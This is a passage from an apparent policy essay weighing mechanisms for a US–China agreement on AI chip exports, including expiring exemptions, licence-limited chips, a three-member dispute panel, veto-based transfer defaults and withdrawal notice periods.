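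*Expiry dates.* An exemption could lapse after two years unless both powers renewed it. The American approval for two Emirati companies already expires in April 2027. Expiry suits AI better than reactors because the patron has to replace the chips anyway. Hardware could enforce the date. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that would do a fixed amount of computation and then stop until an authority issued a new licence. Manufacturers could add a simple version to existing chips through a software update, perhaps within a year of research, but skilled owners might tamper with it or forge licences.

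Finke warns that developers who expect a limit on AI to end will spend the last months preparing to expand. If an exemption were about to end, the partner would instead train as much as it could beforehand. Partners would also hesitate to spend billions on a data centre that might have to close in two years. A patron might therefore refuse expiry dates for fear that its partner would turn to a supplier without them.

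The two powers could give disputes to a panel with one American, one Chinese and a chair from a third country, who would decide by majority. This would have settled the case of B's contract within weeks. But it would also let a single outsider decide what a great power may do for an ally, and the panel would have to read contracts that governments keep secret. Both powers would probably refuse. Finke ranks preserving sovereignty above ease of verification among the things signatories would want, and expects a state with too little freedom under an agreement to be more likely to break it.

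A more modest change would be to decide in advance who benefits from a deadlock. In the NSG, deadlock favored the seller, since China could keep building reactors while other members objected. Scher and colleagues propose the reverse for AI chips. Members would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and the technical body would have to approve each transfer, subject to an American or Chinese veto, so the chips would stay where they were if the two powers disagreed.

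In the scenario, this would have stopped the American shipment to A, but China could still have given B access to a cluster in China, because no chips would cross a border. To prevent that as well, the two powers would have to apply the same default to large cloud contracts, and each could then hold up the other's ordinary business to win concessions on something else. The United States would have the most trade at risk and so the strongest reason to refuse.

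Either power could also leave the agreement. Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, remove its large clusters or permanently disable them. Finke suggests only four months, so that members could respond in time if an outsider began to catch up. Neither rule would be easy to enforce against the United States or China. Finke assumes that neither country could switch off the other's chips, and that breaking the agreement would mainly damage a country's reputation.
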